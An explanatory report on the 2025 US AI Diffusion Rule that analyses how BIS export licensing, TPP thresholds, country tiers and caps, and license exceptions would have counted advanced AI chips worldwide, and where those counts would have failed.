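# The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the attempt to count AI chips worldwide

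## What the rule was, and what US export records showed before it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that required a license, or a conditional exception from one, to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Commerce Department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

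Commerce took eighteen months to formally rescind the rule after announcing that it would. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cited burdens on companies and damage to diplomacy, and promised a regulation to make the rescission formal. A year later, BIS had not issued one. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury advised that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a regulation on a different subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds that the bureau had never enforced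 it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for requiring licenses for every destination, and record-keeping was the least developed of them. The first was to prevent diversion. BIS wrote that companies from China had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not buy at home, and that a worldwide requirement would let officials examine any sale that looked risky. A second aim was to keep the large clusters of chips that train the most capable AI models in places with a low risk of theft or misuse. A third was to preserve US technological leadership, which BIS believed required leaving American companies room to build abroad and leaving ordinary trade mostly alone. BIS gave the aim related to counting chips only part of one sentence, writing that the requirement would give the US government "visibility into the locations, end users,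 and end uses of advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips).

The preamble does not say how officials would assemble that picture. The closest thing to a ledger it describes is a running total of licensed computing power for each country under a cap, which BIS promised to publish in aggregate. The aims were also in tension, because seeing every chip requires a filing for every sale, while keeping trade "largely unimpeded", as the preamble puts it, means excusing as many sales as possible from filing. The rule tried to do both by requiring a license for everyone and then adding exceptions, each with its own lighter paperwork.

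The rule also required a license to export a closed AI model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, if the model was trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Models with published weights were exempt.

### Which chips the rule counted, and in what unit

US export law sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 4A090.a covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain such a chip. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that contain one but belong to another category, such as encryption equipment. A server with eight Nvidia H100s is therefore controlled in the same way as a loose H100.

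Whether a chip belongs in 3A090.a depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reproduces the definition from the technical notes to the category:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, the step a computer repeats when it multiplies matrices. The formula has a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Chip makers already count the two separately when they advertise a speed, so in practice TPP is the advertised peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on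 one scale. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the two products are about the same. If they differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

For the H100, the chip that dominated AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, Nvidia gives a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and 2 × 494.7 × 16 comes to about 15,830. At 8 bits the peak is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. The headline speed on a data sheet is often twice as high because it applies when the chip can skip zeros in the data ("sparsity"). The export definition uses the speed without sparsity.

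Nvidia's next-generation B200 reaches about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. A million TPP is about 63 H100s or 28 B200s. The rule's cap for a typical country, 790 million TPP over three years, is roughly 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s, so a fixed cap allows fewer chips as the chips improve.

A chip falls in 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could install in larger numbers to the same effect. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, is just over the 4,800 threshold with a TPP of 4,992. So is the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video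 games, at about 5,285.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows how precisely a company can fit a chip to these thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it far below 3A090.a and just below the next category down, 3A090.b. That category starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It does not measure memory or the links between chips, both of which matter a good deal for AI work. The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP as the H100. Converting a TPP total into a number of chips also requires knowing the mix of chip models it covers.

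### What a license application tells the government

*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how US export controls work. A company that wants to ship a controlled item first works out the item's category, then checks whether any of three kinds of control apply. List-based controls depend on the item and its destination. End-user controls cover particular buyers, mostly through the Entity List, on which BIS places foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. If none applies, the company can ship without a license and without telling BIS anything. If one does, a license exception may still allow the sale, subject to any conditions BIS has set. Otherwise, the company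 must apply for a license through BIS's online system.

The standard application form asks for the purchaser, any intermediate consignee who will handle the goods, the ultimate consignee, the end user and the specific end use. It also asks for each item's category, quantity, price, manufacturer and technical description. BIS shares applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can in principle reach the President. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, gives a limit of 90 days from registration for a decision or a referral to the President. For some destinations, the regulations set a starting point for the review, such as a "presumption of denial" for countries under a US arms embargo, which leaves the applicant to make the case for approval.

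An export license allows its holder to ship up to a stated quantity. The holder may ship less, ship later, or never ship, and licenses normally run for four years. Adding up the quantities on approved licenses would therefore give an upper limit on deliveries, which could be well above the true number. To address this in the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required each application for advanced AI chips to include a purchase order or an equally firm contract for the actual volume, and to state the total TPP of every item. It also cut the normal license term to one year and required a separate application for each country under a cap. These changes would probably have improved the count more than anything else in the licensing part of the rule, because they would have tied the licensed quantity to a real order in a common unit.

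Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) summarizes a GAO audit which found that license application information was spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that only a few staff at the Defense and Energy departments could open one of the classified systems. Officials at the reviewing agencies also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from licenses without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard terms. The audit covered export licensing in general, not chips, but a worldwide count of chips would have had to draw on the same systems.

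US law distinguishes three kinds of movement, and much of what the government can see depends on which kind it is. If a dealer in California sends a rack of H100 servers to a company in Germany, that is an export. If the German company then ships the rack to a company in Dubai, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the company in Dubai sells the rack to another company in the city, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. All three can require a US license, even if no American is involved in the second or third.

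US export law also covers many goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it covers a chip made abroad if the chip was made using US technology or software, or in a plant whose equipment was itself a product of US technology. Advanced chips generally meet that condition. But the rule applies only to destinations that BIS specifies, and before 2025 the version for advanced computing chips did not apply to the whole world. According to CSIS, American allies mostly lack an equivalent power, so their own export licensing could not be expected to cover the exports that the US rule missed.

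Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) suggests that BIS has extended its foreign direct product rules well beyond what it can enforce outside the United States. A reseller in a third country who has never heard of the requirement will file nothing, and no record will show that an application is missing. The law firm also describes what it calls a significant loophole, in which a company in China could rent time on chips in a data center outside China. Renting computing power does not move a chip, so shipment records would not show the change of user.

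### Who already needed a license

The US expanded its controls on AI chips in steps, and at each step the list of destinations that needed a license determined what BIS would learn. In October 2022, BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to China and to certain companies on the Entity List, but not for those going to other buyers.

The October 2023 revision kept the licensing requirement for all of China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes, and from November 17 extended it to the other countries on three BIS export-control lists. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. The added countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Vietnam and most of Central Asia. Close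 US partners on these lists were exempt.

The same revision also contained a license requirement based on where the buyer was headquartered. Any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau needed a license wherever it took delivery. This covered a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia but not a Malaysian company there. The Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, and exporters later asked BIS whether it had lapsed along with the rest of the rule. On May 31, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS issued guidance that the requirement had remained in effect since November 2023.

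In October 2024, BIS extended its validated end user program to data centers, without adding destinations to the license requirement. A company in a country such as Saudi Arabia could now apply for approval once and then receive chips without a license for each shipment. In the records, one large file about the data center replaced the individual license applications.

Outside these groups, a seller of H100s needed no license unless the particular buyer or use triggered one. This was true of Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and also of India, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it added a new license requirement for the last five of these countries, citing the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) distinguishes this requirement from the older ones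 that the same regulation restored.

### What the records of 2024 contained

Under these controls, BIS had applications in 2024 for sales to the countries it worried about most, but knew far less about sales to other countries. For a data-center chip going to Riyadh, it had an application listing the buyer, stated use and quantity, but it normally had none for the same chip going to Kuala Lumpur.

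License records were incomplete even for countries where advanced chips required a license. Sellers could use two license exceptions to export chips that exceeded the 3A090.a threshold but were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the RTX 4090. For China and the other arms-embargoed countries, the seller had to notify BIS in advance, and a December 2024 GAO report found that BIS had received only 66 such notifications since October 2023. For countries in groups D:1 and D:4, the seller did not have to notify anyone. The H20 needed no license even for China, and the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* criticizes the previous administration for letting it and equivalent chips go "unlicensed and uncontrolled". The H20 was not an advanced AI chip under 3A090.a, and the Diffusion Rule would not have counted it either. Chinese companies still bought it for AI, and a license database would have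 shown none of those purchases.

Customs filings are the other possible record. A company that exports goods worth more than $2,500 from the United States generally files an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System. The declaration lists the exporter, the consignee, the destination, and the type, quantity and value of the goods. Most unlicensed shipments to Canada are exempt. These filings would have recorded an H100 server shipped from California to Malaysia without a license. They do not include computing power, but one could estimate it from the quantity and the model, if the description named the model.

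Exporters have to file only for goods that leave the United States, though, and most advanced AI chips are made elsewhere. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the H100 in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers, many of them also in Asia, built the chips into servers. When one of those manufacturers in Asia shipped servers straight to a customer in Malaysia, no one filed a US export declaration because the goods never entered a US port, even if the seller had its head office in California. If a reexport needed a license, for example from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia, BIS received an application, but there was still no US customs filing. Officials knew what they had approved but had no customs record of what had arrived.

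Shipments of this kind lacked a US export form, and many were also outside US export law. Before the Diffusion Rule, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips covered foreign-made goods only if they were bound for country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or had certain links to companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries. A Taiwanese-made server going to an ordinary Malaysian buyer was therefore often not covered, unless something else brought it under US law, such as a large enough share of American content. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the list of country groups with the word "worldwide".

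The table sets out the main cases as they stood in 2024, for sellers who followed the law and without counting validated end users.

| Sale in 2024 | License application to BIS | US customs export filing |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, United States to a Saudi company | Yes | Yes |
| H100 servers, Taiwan to a Saudi company | Yes | No |
| H100 servers, United States to a Malaysian company | No | Yes |
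| H100 servers, Taiwan to a Malaysian company | No | No |
| H100 servers, Taiwan to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 cards, Taiwan to a company in the UAE | No | No |
| H20 chips, Taiwan to a Chinese company | No | No |
| H100 servers, Taiwan to a US data center | No | No (an import entry instead) |

The two rows for H100 servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia illustrate most of the case for a worldwide requirement. The law treated the two sales quite differently, but in practice the only difference was whether the seller knew who owned the buyer. A Chinese company that hid behind a local firm would have looked exactly like a customer who needed no license. BIS had no list of legitimate sales to compare with suspicious ones. Exporters must keep records of transactions under US export law for five years, and BIS could ask for those records, but only if it knew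 which company to ask and the transaction was under US law.

In the estimate that federal law requires for new paperwork, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to produce 800 additional submissions. It listed license applications, exception filings, record retention and customs declarations as the paperwork requirements affected. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, so 800 is about eight days' work. That seems very low for a rule that covered the whole world. Those submissions could still cover many chips, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of them and a handful of companies do most of the buying. But the low estimate suggests that BIS expected the great majority of sales to go ahead without an application.

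## The worldwide license requirement, the three country groups and the country caps

On paper, the license requirement behind that low estimate covered every foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip "to or within any destination worldwide", where the earlier requirement had applied to listed groups of countries. A license requirement has no effect on goods that US export law does not cover, so BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for these chips to every destination so that the requirement would cover chips made in Taiwan.

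Whether the foreign direct product rule applied to a chip had depended on how the chip was made and where the seller knew it was going. Once the destination test covered "any location worldwide", only how the chip was made still mattered.

Under the new rule, a Taiwanese manufacturer shipping H100 servers directly to an ordinary Malaysian company would have needed a license or a license exception. The Malaysian company would have needed one too if it later sold the servers to another company in Malaysia.

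The worldwide license requirement did not cover the United States. A shipment from Taiwan to Texas is an import, and in-country transfers are those within a foreign country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which covers the part of the requirement that officials kept enforcing, describes that part as applying to "all destinations outside the United States". Chips that American companies bought and installed at home would have produced no license record. BIS also kept the old country lists for the next category down, 3A090.b, so only chips in the top category needed a license worldwide.

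### Three groups of countries

BIS treated applications differently depending on the country. Tier 1 consisted of Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. To qualify, a government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage its companies to use advanced AI in the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Most sales within Tier 1 needed only a license exception and a certificate from the buyer, so BIS was relying on these governments' own controls instead of requiring an application.

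BIS did not publish an assessment of any country against the two tests, and the second is loose enough to allow almost any answer. The list also seems to have changed late. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes a draft that, six days before BIS released the rule, exempted 20 partners from the caps, including Poland and Switzerland. The published list had 18, without those two.

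Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them. A year later, BIS (2026) rewrote the same paragraph of the regulations to let officials consider chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case for buyers in China and Macau, on certain conditions.

Every other country, about 150 by the count in Brookings' *The New AI Diffusion Export Control Rule Will Undermine US AI Leadership*, was in Tier 2. The group included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, where buyers of advanced AI chips had needed licenses since 2023, and Switzerland, Israel, India and Brazil, where most buyers had never needed one. The regulation had no procedure for a country to move up a tier. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized this and recommended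 that any later rule make promotion negotiable in talks with foreign governments. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, expected Tier 2 countries to try to move into Tier 1.

### Location and headquarters

BIS considered where the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters as well as the delivery address, because a company can open a subsidiary almost anywhere to get around a list of countries. The United States appears on a list of export destinations so that an American company's German subsidiary would qualify as a Tier 1 company.

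To receive chips under the Tier 1 exception, a buyer had to be located in Tier 1, with its headquarters and ultimate parent also in Tier 1. For a license application, a Tier 1 location or headquarters was enough for a presumption of approval, but a Tier 3 headquarters led to a presumption of denial wherever the chips were going. The table applies these rules to five buyers that are not approved data-center companies and whose orders are too large for the small-order exception.

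| Buyer's headquarters | Delivery to | Treatment | Country total that would rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | Exception, no license | None |
| Poland | Poland | Presumption of approval up to the cap, then denial | Poland's |
| Poland | Germany | License needed; presumption of approval because of the location | None, since Germany had no cap |
| Germany | Poland | License needed; two clauses overlap | Poland's |
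| China | Poland or Germany | License needed; presumption of denial | Normally none, since BIS would refuse |

It is unclear whether the cap applied to the German company in Poland. One clause of the regulation gave a presumption of approval to companies with headquarters in Tier 1 and did not mention a cap. The next clause applied the cap to any shipment "to or within" a country outside Tier 1, which would cover shipments to Poland regardless of the buyer. In the preamble, BIS described the cap as applying to end users with headquarters outside Tier 1, which would exempt the German company. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the policy in much the same way, listing Tier 1 companies under the presumption of approval and applying the caps to "all other exports".

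BIS was clearer about whether the German company's chips would have counted toward Poland's total. The regulation required officials to add up everything licensed "to each destination", regardless of the buyer. BIS's web page on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives an example in which a company without approved status gets a license and the whole amount counts against the host country.

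Together, these readings would have allowed the German company to use up Poland's allowance, leaving Polish companies to face a policy of denial, and then to keep buying under its own presumption of approval. Poland's total would have passed 790 million TPP even though every license was valid. BIS never enforced the rule, so it never had to choose between the readings, but anyone using the total as a ceiling on licensed chips in a country would have needed to know which readings applied.

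### The country allocation

Each Tier 2 country had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the years 2025 to 2027. BIS did not explain this figure, though it did explain how it set the separate allowances for approved companies. BIS most likely rounded an H100 to 15,800 TPP and multiplied by 50,000, which gives exactly 790 million. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, gives the cap as 50,000 advanced chips and says that it would leave enough for foreign governments, health care providers and other local businesses.

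Officials would review applications with a presumption of approval until licensed sales reached the allocation, and with a policy of denial after that. The allocation was a single amount for all three years, so a country could have used all of it in the first month and then waited until 2028. BIS did not reserve any of it for particular buyers, so a ministry of health and a cloud company would have drawn on the same amount, in the order their licenses were issued. BIS set no allocations for later years, but said it would review them annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

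The rule did not specify how BIS should handle an order larger than what remained of a country's allocation. If Poland had 20 million TPP left, enough for about 1,260 H100s, and a company applied for 4,000, BIS could presumably have licensed a smaller quantity. It could also have refused the order and waited for one that fitted.

A government could as much as double its country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP or roughly 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS would then add the country to a second list, which was empty when the rule came out. A company could start the process itself. If it wanted more than the allocation permitted, it was to say so in its license application and give contact details for officials in the foreign government. The White House described broader arrangements, in which a government would also align its clean energy and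 technology security policies with US policy.

Few countries would probably have obtained the increase quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Biden administration took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

Under the regulation, BIS totals the TPP licensed to each destination "cumulatively beginning in 2025", and the preamble likewise calls the allocation a cumulative maximum for the whole period. A page later, however, the preamble says BIS will total the licensed TPP "in a given calendar year". Read alone, this could mean that the count reset every January, which would allow a country about 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027 instead of 50,000. The regulation is binding, and the calendar-year phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft.

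### One order, from application to count

Suppose a Polish cloud company without approved status orders 500 servers, each with eight H100s, from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The order contains 4,000 chips, more than twice the roughly 1,700 H100s that one buyer could receive in a year under the exception for small orders.

The manufacturer and the buyer first need a purchase order, which they can make conditional on getting the license. That way, the buyer doesn't have to commit money to servers that might never arrive, and officials still get a document with a real quantity.

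Next, the manufacturer calculates the total computing power. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 4,000 chips come to 63,328,000 TPP. The manufacturer enters this total in the online application and may attach a letter showing the calculation. The application can cover only Poland. If the buyer also wanted servers for a site in the Czech Republic, another Tier 2 country, the manufacturer would have to file a second application with its own total, so that BIS could count the right amount against each country's cap.

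Officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then review the application. If Poland has room in its allocation, they start from a presumption of approval, but they can still deny the application if they have concerns about the buyer. When BIS issues the license, it generally limits the quantity to the amount on the purchase order. It then adds 63,328,000 TPP to Poland's running total. The order uses 8 percent of Poland's three-year allocation, leaving about 726.7 million TPP.

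At this point, no server has left Taiwan. The manufacturer has a year to ship, unless it asked for longer in the application or gets an extension later. The procedure did not require anyone to tell BIS whether or when the servers reached Poland. According to the preamble, BIS planned to "use purchase orders provided in license applications" to track each country's progress toward its cap.

These application requirements stayed in the regulations long after Commerce told its officials not to enforce the rule. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, checked its copy on August 26, 2026, and it still included the requirements for a purchase order, a TPP total and a separate application for each capped country.

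### Licensed chips and installed chips

BIS called the allocation an "installed base", which normally means equipment in place and in use, but it planned to count permissions. The difference becomes clear if we follow the Polish order for another year or two and assume some ordinary mishaps.

| Event | Change in Poland's total | Change in H100s in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licenses 4,000 H100s | +63.3 million TPP | None |
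| The manufacturer delivers 3,000 | None | +3,000 |
| The license expires with 1,000 undelivered | None stated in the rule | None |
| BIS issues a new license for those 1,000 | +15.8 million TPP | None |
| The manufacturer delivers them | None | +1,000 |
| 100 chips fail | −1.6 million TPP, if BIS learns of it | −100 |

At the end, Poland has 3,900 working H100s from this order, but the total is 79.2 million TPP, the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. BIS could have avoided most of the gap by subtracting the unused part of an expired license, and perhaps it would have, but the rule did not provide for it. This subtraction matters more when licenses are shorter, because a delayed order is more likely to need a second one. The one-year limit reduced the number of old permissions that could lie unused, but it risked counting the same chips twice.

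BIS wrote that chips would also stop counting toward the allocation after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale." It could have tracked some of these events through its own records. A company moving chips from Poland to the Czech Republic would have needed a license or an exception for the reexport, and officials who licensed the move could have subtracted the chips from Poland's count and added them to the Czech Republic's. They could have handled a licensed resale within Poland the same way, but if they forgot to subtract the chips, Poland's count would have included them twice.

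BIS would have relied on others to report chips that burned out or disappeared. The rule required only approved data-center companies to report attrition, and their chips were already excluded from the country totals, so their reports would not have affected the country caps. Ordinary licensed buyers had no such duty. They would have had little reason to report failed chips until their country was close to its cap and needed the room for new ones.

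This also left room for fraud. A buyer who had secretly resold a thousand chips to China could report them as failed and ask for a thousand more. BIS could have asked for evidence or sent an official to look, but the rule set no standard of proof for attrition. If the buyer reported nothing, the thousand chips would have stayed in Poland's total, so the count would have been most misleading about diverted chips, the ones BIS most wanted to find.

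BIS excluded chips shipped before 2025 from each country's total, so a country that already had 30,000 H100s and a country that had none would both have started at zero. The total therefore could never have served as an inventory. The exclusion is defensible for a cap, which is meant to limit new sales, and counting earlier chips would have penalized countries for purchases that were lawful at the time. The total also left out chips that arrived under a license exception or went to an approved company. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that it left out Nvidia's H20s as well.

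Some of these errors make the total too high and others make it too low, so the total is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of chips in a country. It would have been a fair upper limit on the chips that a country received under licenses issued since the start of 2025.

### The public dashboard

BIS promised "timely updates to the public" on the country totals and set up a web page for them. The page linked to a PDF table of each country's allocation and the TPP "licensed to date". A company planning a data center in Poland needed to know how much of the country's allocation was left before it signed a contract.

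BIS revised the page after the rule came out. An early copy is marked "Last updated on January 15, 2025", the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. A later copy is dated February 10, three weeks into the Trump administration. BIS counted exports and reexports from January 1, 2025 in the first copy, but from January 13, the day the rule took effect, in the second. The page does not show whether any country's total had changed, because the figures were in the PDF.

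Twelve days matter little over three years, but the sentence containing the date has a bigger problem, because it refers to exports while the table's heading refers to licenses. Suppose BIS had granted a license in December 2024 for 5,000 H100s to the United Arab Emirates, and the seller had shipped them in March 2025. Those chips would count under the sentence, because they left after the starting date, but not under the heading or the regulation's formula, because BIS had licensed them the year before. Licenses at that time normally ran for four years, so this discrepancy could have affected a good deal of computing power.

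For countries such as India, the count would instead have been too low. Companies did not have to comply with the new license requirement until May 15, 2025, so until then a seller could normally ship H100s to an Indian company without a license. BIS wrote that it would count exports from January 13, but the formula in the regulation could count only licensed ones. For the first four months, India's total would have stayed at or near zero however many chips arrived. Only countries whose buyers already needed licenses, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, could have accumulated large totals. Commerce stopped enforcement two days before the deadline, so the dashboard's totals for all Tier 2 countries could never have been compared on the same basis.

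Even a working dashboard would have been of limited use to a company in a hurry, because it showed licenses already granted, not applications under review. Two companies could each have seen room under the cap for their order, applied in the same week, and then learned that only one order fit. And in a country with a single licensed buyer, competitors could have learned the exact size of that buyer's order from the aggregate total.

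### One cap for every country

The Tier 2 country cap did not depend on population, the size of the economy, existing data centers or the risk of diversion. India, with about 1.45 billion people, and Iceland, with about 390,000, had the same allocation. That works out to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland.

The Carnegie Endowment thought a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents would cover much of the commercial use in most countries, since most data centers hold far fewer chips. But it thought India would probably reach the cap quickly and should have had a higher one. Brookings objected more strongly, describing the caps as an "artificial scarcity" that the United States was imposing on the whole middle group.

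The country cap was arguably never meant to cover the largest buyers. A company approved as a validated end user had its own allowance, separate from the country's. By 2027, a single company with national approval could have had about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country, more than six times the country's allocation, and several such companies could have operated in the same country. BIS wrote that it intended the country allocations to encourage companies to qualify for approval. On that view, BIS more or less expected a company such as an Indian cloud provider to reach the cap and then apply for approval.

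A cap that pushed large buyers from ordinary licenses into approved-company status made sense for record-keeping. An ordinary license produces one set of documents before delivery, while an approved company had to report its chips twice a year, so the records would have improved as quantities grew. A cap based on population or economic output would have pushed fewer large buyers to switch, because the largest countries would have had the most room to keep buying under ordinary licenses.

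The answer is weaker for a country whose companies could not get approval. Applicants had to meet demanding security standards, and one clause of the rule made national approval depend on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States. Large American cloud companies would probably have qualified more easily. Brookings objected to this, arguing that a few US companies would end up distributing a limited supply of chips, and only in some of the countries. India might have had to choose between renting computing power from an American company and negotiating with Washington so that an Indian company could own it. A larger country cap would have eased that choice, but it would also have left more of India's chips in a total that recorded licenses rather than deliveries.

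## Shipments that needed no license, and what each had to report

A buyer could avoid the country caps if its purchase fit one of three new license exceptions. Under an exception, no official reviews the sale. The seller decides that the sale meets the conditions and ships. Each of the three exceptions required different paperwork, which determined what BIS learned about the sale. Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was for companies in the partner countries, Low Processing Performance (LPP) was for small purchases, and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) was for factories and warehouses.

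### AIA: companies in partner countries

AIA set no limit on quantity for companies that were entirely within Tier 1, including their parent companies. A German cloud company could buy 500,000 H100s, for example. It could later sell them to a French company or another German one, because AIA also covered reexports and in-country transfers.

The seller had to tell the buyer the export category of the goods, obtain a signed certificate from the company that would own them, and state in writing with each shipment that it was using AIA. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* reproduces the certificate, in which the owner makes three promises. It will not pass the chips to a use or user that US export law prohibits. It will not send them to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS. It will not rent them to such a company for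 training an AI model whose weights fall under the rule's controls, which a shipment record would not show.

The certificate has no space for a quantity. The model wording calls for the owner's name, a general description of the goods with their export category, and a signature, title and date. The sample description, "Boards classified under ECCN 4A090.a" (an ECCN is an export category number), could cover any number of boards. The certificate also does not include the chips' address or intended use, and the owner signs it only once.

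Most of these certificates would have stayed in the sellers' files. A seller had to email one to BIS only if the owner was receiving a cumulative 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s.

The regulation is inconsistent about when a seller must send the certificate to BIS. Its opening paragraph requires the seller to obtain the certificate "and submit it to BIS" before shipping, and mentions no threshold. The threshold appears only in the last sentence of a later paragraph. If only the opening paragraph applied, BIS would have received the name of every company in 18 countries that bought advanced AI chips under the exception. BIS almost certainly meant the threshold to apply, because the preamble refers to "certain large orders", and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025) also describes the duty as covering large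 quantities only. A cautious seller might still have submitted every certificate.

AIA does not specify the period over which the "cumulative" total builds up, or whether a seller must include chips from other sellers. Suppose a German company buys 10,000 H100s from each of two server makers. The orders total about 317 million TPP, well over the threshold, but each seller has supplied only 158 million and may not know about the other. The buyer does not have to state on the certificate what it already owns, so if each seller counts only its own sales, BIS receives no report.

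The seller had to send the certificate before the "initial" shipment. That timing makes sense for a single large order but is awkward for a customer who starts with 1,000 chips and passes 16,000 two years later. Once BIS had a certificate, later shipments to that owner required no further report, so the certificate would have been the same for an owner of 20,000 H100s as for an owner of 200,000.

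The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a second source of data on chips shipped from the United States. In *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025), it told exporters to enter the code C73 on customs declarations for AIA shipments and C74 for ACM shipments. Officials could have added up the quantities on all declarations with these codes. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany had no US declaration, so they would not have been included.

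### LPP: small purchases

LPP allowed one owner to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year anywhere outside Tier 3, provided the owner's headquarters and ultimate parent were also outside Tier 3. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the same limit at about 742 B200s, or fewer than 500 of Nvidia's later GB300s.

The White House described this as an allowance for orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips, but the regulation set an annual limit, so a buyer could not avoid it by splitting a purchase into several orders. The limit reset each January. From 2025 to 2027, a company could have bought up to about 5,100 H100s, none of which would have appeared in its country's total.

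The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the owner as the "ultimate parent entity", so ten subsidiaries of one group would have shared a single allowance. The seller had to ship directly to the owner. Goods could pass through intermediaries such as freight companies, but LPP did not cover sales through a distributor or in-country transfers.

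These restrictions would have improved the records, because the certificate would have named the real owner rather than a dealer. They would have inconvenienced small buyers, who may well prefer to order from a local reseller. They would also have made some secondhand sales harder than new ones. A Polish university could have bought 50 new H100s from Taiwan with a certificate, but it would have needed a license to sell them to another Polish university.

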